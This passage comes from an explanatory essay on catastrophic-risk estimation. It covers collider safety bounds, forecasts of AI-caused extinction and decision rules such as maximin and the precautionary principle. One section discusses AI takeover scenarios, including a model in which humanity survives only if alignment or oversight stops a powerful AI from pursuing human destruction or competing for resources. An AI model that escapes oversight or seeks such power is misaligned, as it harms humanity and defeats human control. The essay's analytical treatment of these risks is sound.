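| Busza, most cautious assumptions | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 deaths |

Busza's figures are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it. Kent explains that they correspond to a risk at which cosmic rays would, on average, have made one dangerous strangelet on the Moon by now. Even then the Moon would have had a 37% chance of escaping, so its survival is poor evidence against a risk that high. Its survival isn't evidence for such a risk either, and if current physics is right, the true risk is zero.

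Both groups at first misread their own results. Dar's group wrote that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but their bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year adds up to 1 over that period, which allows a high probability of destroying the Earth. Busza's group wrote that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew such remarks after Kent objected, and said that the theoretical arguments were convincing enough on their own. According to Kent, the US government had already authorised the experiments, based partly on the first version.

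### Kent's argument from expected deaths

The last column of the table is the basis of Kent's objection, which runs as follows:

1. No government would allow RHIC to run if it were certain to kill 120 people, whatever physicists might learn from it.
2. A 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths.
3. So a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is not enough, by itself, to show that the experiment is acceptable.

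Kent supports the second premise with two common assumptions: that people dislike risk, and that killing N people is at least N times as bad as killing one. The physicist who led CERN's panel on the question called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Someone who ignores very small probabilities could defend the physicist's view, since the bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is far below both Buffon's threshold and Condorcet's. Kent's premise leaves out future generations, so a critic can't dismiss it as another argument that depends on astronomical numbers.

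Kent then asks what bound would be low enough. British rules on radioactive waste capped the risk of an accident that would typically kill about five people at one in a million per year, or 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. Dividing that by the six billion people a global catastrophe would kill gives a limit of roughly 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If the 10¹⁷ people who might live over the next billion years count too, the limit falls to about 10⁻²².

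Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven had considered a much looser standard, the "asteroid test", which accepts a man-made extinction risk if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Dar's bound on the risk narrowly fails even this test. Kent rejects the test anyway, because an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes. He concedes more to the objection that his calculations omit the benefits of physics, accepting that benefits might justify running a risk but arguing that they can't make it negligible.

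The 10⁻¹⁵ standard is the least practical part of Kent's paper. The chance of a mistake in any argument about untested physics is far greater than that, so no argument could show that an experiment met the standard. Kent's own article mistakenly doubled Busza's most cautious bound, an error he did not correct until 2015. His practical advice still holds despite this problem. He wants governments to agree on acceptable risks before anyone proposes an experiment, and to have people with no stake in the experiment check the safety case.

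### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

A report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion gives that chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord and colleagues write X for the disaster and A for the soundness of the argument:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of disaster.

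1. The sound case contributes 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, or about 10⁻⁹.
2. The flawed case contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶.
3. The total is just over 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the figure in the report.

Refining the report's calculation would barely change this total, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the calculation is flawed. The correction matters only for very low estimates. If the report's estimate had been 10%, the same inputs would give a total of about 10%.

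A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is a plausible assumption. Journals retract about six papers in 100,000, but one statistical model that Ord and colleagues cite estimates that they would retract between one and ten in a thousand if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal. Most of those errors were rounding and copying mistakes, and none of this evidence is about collider physics, so at best it supports the assumption's order of magnitude.

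An argument can fail in its calculations, its model or its underlying theory. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out reactions involving lithium-7. They expected four to eight megatons and got fifteen, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds the example of the space shuttle Challenger, where the engineers' analysis gave too little weight to how the rubber seals would behave on a morning colder than their data covered. More precise arithmetic would not have helped.

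Dar's argument has about 30 steps. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, far higher than the final bound. The argument did have a gap. After RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to observe it if the planet had been destroyed. They corrected for this and got a bound of less than 10⁻¹² a year, lower than Dar's. So an argument for safety can be flawed while its conclusion is right, which matters for estimating the hardest number in the formula.

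### Are the inputs arbitrary?

P(X|not A) is the risk of disaster if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it should be, yet the estimated total risk is almost proportional to it. If it is 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻³, the total drops back to about 10⁻⁹ and the correction disappears. A critic can fairly question replacing a physicist's calculation with two guesses.

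One answer is that quoting the physicist's figure of one in a billion also involves a guess. If the argument behind it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the total risk stays below twice that figure only if the risk in the flawed case is below about one in a million. People who repeat the figure have assumed the risk is that low, usually without noticing, and they would have to defend that assumption if they used the formula.

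Ord and colleagues also work backwards from an acceptable number of expected deaths for the LHC. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running it, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of a disaster that kills everyone must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument is only one in 10,000, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They think it would be overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

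Physicists might object that 0.15% is absurdly high. For a strangelet disaster to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, exist in negatively charged clumps, form in the collider, survive being slowed down and then consume ordinary matter. A mistake in the reasoning about the Moon would not make the first three conditions any more plausible. This is a good reply, but it is the kind of substantive argument that Ord and colleagues ask for, and it uses evidence that the cosmic-ray bound leaves out.

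They answer several other objections:

- Extra uncertainty might seem as likely to lower the risk as to raise it. But when the stated figure is one in a billion, nearly every other value is higher.
- Their own reasoning might be wrong. If there is a 90% chance that it is, and the report's 10⁻⁹ should stand, the combined estimate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷. That is still a hundred times the report's figure.
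- The method might seem to forbid dropping a pencil, since no proof of safety is infallible. But nobody has described how a falling pencil could end the world, and failing to drop it seems just as likely to do so.

The reply about the pencil works only if the mechanism deserves some credence, because anyone can invent a story in which a harmless act ends the world. So P(X|not A) has to depend on how plausible the story is, and judging that takes knowledge of the subject.

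Combining several arguments can also reduce the uncertainty. In a 2008 study, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments, in sequence, that any black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider would not be dangerous. Black holes that small should evaporate at once. If they don't, those created by cosmic rays should keep an electric charge, and if charged black holes were dangerous, they would already have done their damage. If they do lose their charge, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or those created by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. There would be danger only if all three arguments failed. The arguments share some physics, so their probabilities of failure can't simply be multiplied.

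The LHC has collided protons since 2009, with long breaks. Its safe operation does almost nothing to settle the dispute, because a safe run would be nearly certain whether the risk were one in a million or one in a billion.

### AI without records or a theory

The Moon's craters provide a record for estimating how often asteroids strike, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic of a probability in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

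To estimate the probability of an event by induction, people use a reference class of past cases. Car insurers look at similar drivers, and choosing a different comparison group might change their estimate by about 20%. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have looked at animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these cases is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, the main things a forecaster needs to know.

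Scientists can use deduction from theory to estimate the risk of an asteroid causing a global catastrophe, even though nobody has seen one do so. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate how often larger ones occur from the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency. They use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Some forecasters have tried something similar for AI by estimating how much computation a brain performs and when machines will match it. Their assumptions are much shakier, and the result doesn't address whether people could control those machines.

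The remaining basis for such estimates is subjective judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". Good forecasters draw on past cases and theories even when they can't spell out how, but their skill doesn't help when there are no relevant cases or theories. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such forecasts to justify burdensome public policies, though not to people making them. They think a government must be able to explain such policies to the people who bear the burden.

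The argument is strong against any precise figure and weaker against rough ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. The argument also applies to reassuring figures. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that their reasoning is flawed, and the risk of extinction is 5% in that case, the formula from the collider debate gives at least 0.05%, or 500 in a million. Both inputs are guesses, but a sceptic who keeps the lower figure needs to be extremely sure of an argument about a technology that, by Narayanan and Kapoor's account, nobody can model.

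### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is a tournament that they consider the best exercise of its kind up to 2024. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and specialists in various dangers. Tarsney's figures of 6% and 1% for extinction from all causes come from the same project.

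The median AI expert estimated a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A quarter of the experts said 0.25% or less, and a quarter said 12% or more. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and three-quarters said 1% or less. The organisers counted a fall in the world population to below 5,000 as extinction.

Participants spent months trying to persuade one another and earned rewards for doing so, but few changed their minds. In a smaller follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Much of the disagreement came from broad differences in how the two groups thought the world works.

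The samples are not neutral either. In the tournament, 42% of the specialists had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The wording of a question also affects the answers, at least for people new to the subject. Members of the public gave a median estimate of existential risk of 5% with one phrasing and one in 15 million with another.

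Under the cost-benefit methods that Shulman and Thornley use, estimates of 0.38% and 3% would both justify some spending, provided that the spending works. Whether to halt AI development is much harder to decide, because halting would cost so much that an eightfold difference in the risk could reverse the answer.

### Why overestimates of rare events escape detection

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that comparing the two groups' forecasting records is a poor way to decide which to trust, because ordinary scoring hardly penalises people who exaggerate rare risks. Under the Brier score, the penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an event has a true chance of one in a million and doesn't happen. A forecaster who said 1% incurs a penalty of 0.0001, and one who said one in a million incurs practically none.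 Their logarithmic scores, which depend on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, differ by about 0.01. Luck on an everyday question makes a much bigger difference to a forecaster's score than either of these gaps.

In one example, two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event. F reports it exactly, and G does the same but never reports less than 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident that F will outscore G under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score.

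This is because F's average advantage is tiny. If G's floor is ε, here 0.01, the advantage is on the order of ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score. The effect of luck on the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. Reducing it below F's advantage therefore takes around 1/ε⁴ = 10⁸ forecasts under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ = 10¹² under the Brier score.

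These totals assume that F and G forecast different events. If they answer the same questions, they get identical scores whenever the true probability is above 1%, so luck on those questions doesn't affect the comparison. About 100,000 questions are then enough under either score, or about a thousand if every question concerns an event with a chance below 1%. A simpler check is to count how many of the events happen. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events, about five should happen, and if none does, the forecasts were probably too high.

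So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call such exaggeration undetectable. But the check requires hundreds of rare events that resolve within a reasonable time, and it assumes that skill at forecasting them carries over to AI. Nobody knows whether someone who estimates the risk of dam failures well can also estimate the risk from superintelligence well. This is again the problem of the missing reference class, which is the better objection.

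They also suspect that scoring rules push forecasters' estimates upwards. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so a forecaster with a wide range in mind has reason to report a figure near the top. But such a figure isn't necessarily an exaggeration. If a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, the average is about 0.5%, which is close to the top of the range and is the figure used to calculate expected value.

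### What rough numbers can do

Hickman (2024), an employee of the forecasting website Metaculus, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argues that they make forecasts too, but in words rather than numbers. They say that the risk is not urgent and that restricting AI development would probably increase it, and Hickman asks by how much. People understand words like "unlikely" very differently, and numbers at least let two people see where they disagree.

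She imagines one person who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Then AI helps someone carry out a cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand. The second had expected the attack and moves only to 10.2%.

The first person's numbers are inconsistent. This person started with an overall risk of one in a million, but a 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand already implies an overall risk of at least one in 100,000. To be consistent with the starting figure, the risk after an attack could be at most one in 10,000. The mistake supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the person had used the words "negligible" and "worrying" instead of numbers.

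Hickman also values forecasts for how they change over time. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion. Newspaper reports at the time flatly contradicted one another. This example shows that pooled judgment can work for a surprising event. But invasions have happened often and the question resolved within months, so the example does not show that pooled judgment works for unprecedented events.

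Her suggestion to look at who has been right about AI so far is more promising. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.3% chance to AI earning a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Specialists gave it 8.6%. Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, were further off. This is a reason to trust their low estimate of extinction risk less, but only slightly, because a person can underestimate how fast AI improves and still be right about whether people will keep control of it.

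### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

There are many more recent figures, but they are hard to compare with those from the tournament. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, September 2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%, and that Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which may not mean extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for producing such figures.

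An MIT survey in June 2026 asked 272 experts about catastrophes within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 types of risk more than a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe. Because a large financial loss alone would meet that definition, these answers are weak evidence about the likelihood of extinction.

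The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is a better guide to how opinion is moving, though it doesn't cover extinction. In spring 2026, panel members rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, as they had nine months earlier. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had been more sceptical, moved about twice as far, which narrowed the gap. A higher rating doesn't necessarily mean that a forecaster expects more harm. About 70% of the superforecasters and 58% of the experts thought AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years.

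### Four layers of safety

Another approach is to break the question into parts. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, list four ways for humanity to survive:

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
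- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four failure probabilities, each conditional on the earlier layers having failed. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴ = 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, it is 0.9⁴ = 65.61%. Someone who thinks each has a 10% chance of failing gets 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

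The pessimist's result is 6,561 times the optimist's, although their failure rates for each layer differ only by a factor of nine. The model therefore turns ordinary disagreements about each layer into enormous ones about the total, much like the disagreement in the tournament. Using the model also doesn't prevent arithmetic errors. The paper gives a risk of between 24% and 81% if each layer has between a 5% and a 25% chance of holding, but the lower figure should be 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

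They still think the model supports a risk of at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, there is at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. To keep the total risk under 5%, alignment and oversight together must then have at least a 75% chance of working. They find such confidence hard to justify, arguing that powerful AI systems are likely to compete with people for resources and that small risks of failed oversight build up over time.

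The 5% is not comparable with the tournament's 3% because it covers a few thousand years, not the period to 2100, and includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy. It also depends on the number of layers. Cappelen and colleagues mention that there could be other ways to survive but leave them out. A fifth layer with an even chance of holding would cut the 6.25% to about 3.1%.

Dependence between the layers matters as much. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) discusses this problem for technical safeguards. Three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time fail together one time in a thousand if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they share a cause. Cappelen and colleagues account for this by making each probability conditional on the earlier failures. That is correct, but such probabilities are difficult to estimate, because one has to imagine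 a world where a ban has already failed and then judge how well alignment would go there.

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, questions whether one successful layer is enough. The model fits what she calls decisive risks, in which somebody or something with central control destroys humanity abruptly. Other risks accumulate, as when a financial system gradually becomes fragile until a shock brings it down, without any single bank causing the crash. Even AI that never becomes extremely powerful could weaken economies, governments and armies in this way, so a technical plateau might not end the danger. If a plateau has a 50% chance of occurring but still leaves a 10% risk of such a collapse, the total risk rises by five percentage points, from 6.25% to 11.25%.

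Vredenburgh also doubts one proposed route to a ban, in which a serious accident frightens the world into acting. A system that is slowly becoming fragile may have no accidents until it is too late. She would rather have regulators test how well institutions withstand shocks, as central banks have tested commercial banks since the 2008 crisis.

The model is more useful for locating a disagreement than for settling it. Two people whose estimates are 0.01% and 60% can find out which layer they disagree about and look for evidence on it. The paper concedes in a footnote that a planner may need a different number, the probability of doom given a particular safety strategy, which its table doesn't supply.

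### Calculations in the academic literature

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked at how peer-reviewed research handles these questions. They searched two large databases in September 2024 and found 233 entries on AI and existential or catastrophic risk. Removing duplicates and papers that dealt with the subject only in passing left 81. At least two of the three authors read each paper.

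Bareis and colleagues found that calculations of probabilities, thresholds and dates were very common in the papers they reviewed. One paper speculates that AI agents built on language models could cut the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05%. Another proposes 5% as a minimum acceptable level of AI risk. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make their authors seem objective and make readers feel that somebody must act. Hardly any of the papers discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI development depends on.

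The review is good evidence of common practices in this literature, but it doesn't report how many of the 81 papers made such calculations. It acknowledges that two databases don't cover every scientific view, and its search excluded the blogs, books and institute reports where much of the debate takes place. Showing that a number has rhetorical force doesn't show that it is wrong. The review's point about missing inputs is more useful to a forecaster. Forecasters can measure investment and the supply of chips, and including them could move an estimate in either direction.

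## Rules for choosing without agreed probabilities

When experts disagree as widely as they do about AI, a policy's break-even probability can easily lie between their estimates, and a government then cannot use expected value to decide. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) notes that decision science has no consensus solution for uncertain catastrophes. There are several competing rules, and each requires the user to make some other judgment in place of the missing probability.

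In this example, a government must permit or restrict a new technology that might be dangerous. The numbers measure how good or bad each result would be.

| | Technology is safe | Technology is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | 100 | −1,000 |
| Restrict | 10 | 10 |

If p is the probability that the technology is unsafe, permitting it has an expected value of 100(1 − p) − 1,000p, or 100 − 1,100p. Restricting it is worth 10. The two are equal when p is 90/1,100, or about 8.2%. If expert estimates of p run from 0.1% to 12% and nobody can tell which are better, the expected value of permitting could be anywhere from 98.9 to −32.

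One shortcut is to treat the two possibilities as equally likely, which makes permitting worth −450. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *‘We simply do not know’*, calls this principle essentially arbitrary, because not knowing the probabilities is no more reason to assume they are equal than to assume any other values. Using the midpoint of the experts' range, about 6%, makes permitting worth 33 and reverses the decision.

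### Maximin, regret and sets of probabilities

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst result of permitting is −1,000 and the worst result of restricting is 10, so the government restricts. The rule needs no probabilities, only a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst. But the government would still restrict if permitting a safe technology were worth a million instead of 100, because that value plays no part in the decision.

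Minimax regret takes some account of lost benefits. The regret of a choice is the gap between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances, and the rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. If the technology is safe, restricting it has a regret of 90. If it is unsafe, permitting it has a regret of 1,010. The government therefore restricts it again, but would permit it if a safe technology were worth more than 1,020. With only two options and two possibilities, this rule always gives the same answer as assuming a 50% chance of each possibility. Someone who adopts it to avoid naming a probability therefore still acts as if the technology were quite likely to be unsafe.

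Maximin and minimax regret can disagree, and then it isn't obvious which is the cautious rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson about a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, be unnecessary or fail, and would harm animals that drink the water. The lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5. The worst result of treating the lake is −17, when it dies anyway, and the worst result of leaving it alone is −12, so maximin favours leaving it alone. But the maximum regret is 5 for treatment and 7 for inaction, so minimax regret favours treatment. Hansson considers inaction the precautionary choice because its worst case is milder. Other writers prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

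Under a third rule, the government calculates each option's expected value at every probability in the experts' range and picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Permitting has a lowest expected value of −32, at a probability of 12%, so the government restricts. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* relates this kind of pessimism to ambiguity aversion, the idea that people who lack precise probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The rule also fits the common preference for bets with known odds in Ellsberg's urn.

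This rule is less extreme than maximin. If the highest estimate were 5%, permitting would be worth at least 45 and the government would permit. The rule's weakness is that only the highest estimate affects the decision. One expert who says 12% outweighs twenty who say 1%, and if that expert lowered the estimate to 8%, the decision would change. Whoever chooses which experts to include may therefore determine the policy.

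### Weak and strong precaution

Environmental law has its own rule, the precautionary principle. Under the weak form, uncertainty does not justify inaction. The 1992 Rio Declaration applies this to threats of serious or irreversible damage, where a lack of full scientific certainty must not delay "cost-effective measures". The strong form treats uncertainty as a reason to act. The Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers, officials and activists wrote in 1998, is closer to the strong form. It calls for precautions before cause and effect are fully established, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

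*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) describes the strong form as requiring governments to regulate any scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. The ​test of plausibility is minimal. Under this form, the government in the example must restrict the technology. Under the weak form, it may not reject restriction merely because nobody has proved the technology unsafe, but it could still permit the technology for other reasons.

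Sunstein considers the weak form a truism, though he cites a 1998 poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly steps on global warming until its dangers were certain. The philosopher Daniel Steel argues that the weak form also limits which decision rules a government may use. If cost-benefit analysis requires probabilities and nobody has them, the government has to use a method that works without them.

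### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify when the strong form is reasonable. In an example that Sunstein quotes, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Nobody knows the odds. Taking the second option seems sensible, and Gardiner's explanation draws on conditions that John Rawls had set out when using maximin in his theory of justice. Gardiner would apply maximin only if all four of these hold:

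1. Nobody has reliable probabilities. The example meets this condition only in part, because the experts agree on limits of 0.1% and 12%. Those limits do not settle the decision, however.
2. The decision-maker cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. Restriction guarantees 10, so this depends on what the other 90 represents. Slightly cheaper cosmetics would meet the condition and a cure for malaria would not.
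3. The rejected option could have an unacceptable result. A score of −1,000 qualifies if it stands for mass death. The guaranteed 10 also has to be tolerable.
4. The threat is realistic. Nothing in the table can establish this, and the government would need evidence about the technology itself.

The second condition is a problem for Gardiner. If the scores measure how much the government cares about each result, a gain of 90 is not small. If the government cared little for the gain, the 100 should be something like 12. The break-even probability would then fall to about 0.2%, and expected value would favour restriction over nearly all of the experts' range. The philosopher Greg Bognar similarly objects that treating unknown outcomes as equally likely and maximising expected utility gives the same results as Gardiner's rule wherever that rule applies.

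Gardiner's defenders can reply that assigning equal chances creates an illusion of control. Hansson calls this the "tuxedo fallacy", the mistake of treating the real world as a casino with known odds. Another reply, from the economist Jonathan Aldred, is that some outcomes are too bad for any gain to outweigh, so they do not belong on the same scale as gains. This gives Gardiner's rule a distinct role, but it also commits the government to giving up any benefit, however large, to avoid a credible threat of such an outcome.

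Gardiner thought climate change met his conditions because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein replies that higher energy prices, and the unemployment and poverty they might cause, should matter a good deal to everyone. He adds that another of Gardiner's examples, genetically modified crops, now looks badly out of date. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and denies that any single decision rule captures what people mean by precaution, citing the variety of safety practices in navigation.

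### When every option is dangerous

Sunstein's best-known objection to strong precaution is that it forbids everything, including inaction. For example, a technology that might cause a catastrophe might also, if it is safe, be the only way to stop a pandemic, so strong precaution would forbid both allowing it and banning it.

| | Safe, not needed | Unsafe | Safe, and needed to stop a pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
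| Permit | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Restrict | 10 | 10 | −1,000 |

The strong principle now rules out both options, permitting because the technology might be unsafe and restricting because the pandemic might come. Maximin ranks them equally because their worst outcomes are equally bad. If the pandemic were slightly worse than the accident, maximin would require the government to permit the technology, and if it were slightly milder, to restrict it, however likely either disaster was. A rough probability would be more useful. If the state in the third column has a probability of at least 4.2%, permitting has the higher expected value even when the chance that the technology is unsafe is 12%.

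Sunstein gives real cases in which precautions can cause other harms. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Long drug trials protect patients from bad drugs but also delay their access to good ones. The head of the EPA worried that a strict limit on arsenic in tap water would make some local water systems too expensive and drive people to private wells with even more arsenic. Sunstein thinks precaution seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. They feel losses more strongly than forgone gains, and tend to assume that nature is benign.

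The economist Alan Randall replies that Sunstein attacks a version of the precautionary principle that few people hold. Most versions apply only to severe harms, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. This reply is fair for asbestos, the usual example of a government waiting too long for proof, but less so for a technology that might either cause a pandemic or stop one.

Steel gives a more precise answer. A usable precautionary principle, he argues, specifies a harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution that are in proportion to one another. Proportionality requires consistency, meaning that the principle must not also forbid the precaution it recommends, and efficiency, meaning that the government chooses the cheapest consistent precaution. Suppose laboratory results suggest that the technology is unsafe, while the pandemic is only a conjecture. If the government requires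 laboratory evidence, only the first danger meets the standard, so the government can restrict the technology without contradicting itself. If the evidence for both dangers is equally good, it has to look for another precaution.

So a precautionary principle can be coherent. But to apply Steel's version, the government has to compare how well the evidence supports each danger, which is similar to comparing how likely each one is.

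### The charge of unlimited caution

Phillips-Robins imagines a regulator considering a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives over ten years. Experts see a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term problem, which could harm millions of people. Maximin requires the regulator to reject the drug. Gardiner would not apply maximin here, because the regulator has a usable probability and cares a great deal about the lives saved. The example refutes maximin as a general rule, but not Gardiner's restricted version.

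Economists made a similar complaint about Rawls, that only someone infinitely averse to risk would choose maximin. In his 2024 article, Sunstein rejects this complaint when probabilities are wholly unknown, because a critic must assume some probabilities to show that the caution is excessive. He concedes that the complaint can succeed when the probabilities fall within a known range. In the first table, a government following maximin would restrict even if every expert put the danger between 0.001% and 0.002%.

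Sunstein also raises a more practical difficulty with maximin. Suppose a country faces twenty possible catastrophes of unknown probability and twenty lesser disasters, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it spends whatever it takes to remove the first catastrophe, it may have nothing left for anything else. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, though he allowed for exceptions. He is more favorable to it in the 2024 article. He thinks strong precautions are reasonable, even if they later prove excessive, when a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He would still have regulators estimate the cost of following the rule.

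A government that has probabilities can be cautious without ignoring the benefits. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes giving worse outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify. One version multiplies the improvement over the worst outcome by the square of its probability. Permitting the technology is then worth −1,000 + 1,100(1 − p)², and the break-even probability falls from 8.2% to 4.2%. Doubling the benefit of a safe technology to 200 would raise the break-even probability to about 8.3% but wouldn't change the answer maximin gives. Buchak argues that when governments take risks on behalf of future people whose attitudes to risk they don't know, they should be about as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Her rule avoids the charge of unlimited caution, but it can't be used without probabilities.

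### Deciding which threats are realistic

Almost every defender of precaution wants to exclude far-fetched threats. Phillips-Robins objects that this reintroduces probabilities. A regulator might accept a 0.01% risk of an accident at a nuclear plant but not a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory. Setting different thresholds for different harms requires numerical probabilities, which the regulator could then use for cost-benefit analysis.

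Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, replies that a threat must pass a threshold of credibility before its size matters. Once it passes, a greater harm justifies acting on weaker evidence. In Hopster's view, the fear that 5G phone networks damage health fails the test, so the number of people who might be affected is irrelevant. The threshold prevents huge imagined harms from making up for missing evidence. It is a weaker answer to Phillips-Robins for threats that pass. If doubling the harm halves the probability needed for action, the government is close to calculating expected value.

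A credibility test needs no number, however, if it assesses the quality of the argument for a threat. The bioethicist David Resnik would ask whether a hypothesis is coherent, explains the facts and has precedents. Hansson has developed a fuller procedure for "mere possibility arguments", his term in *Great Uncertainty* (2004) for arguments that draw a conclusion simply from the fact that an action might have some consequence. In one of his examples, a smoker who hears that cigarettes can kill replies that, according to the newspapers, so can eggs, meat and milk. By using "can" for both, the smoker ignores the much stronger evidence that cigarettes kill.

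The procedure in Hansson (2011), *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, has five steps:

1. Look for other mere possibilities that point in different directions.
2. Have scientists refute the arguments or make them more specific.
3. Apply two tests of symmetry to the arguments that remain.
4. Take an argument more seriously if the technology is novel, if its effects have no limit in space or time, or if it interferes with complex systems.
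5. Look for a course of action that people could still defend in retrospect.

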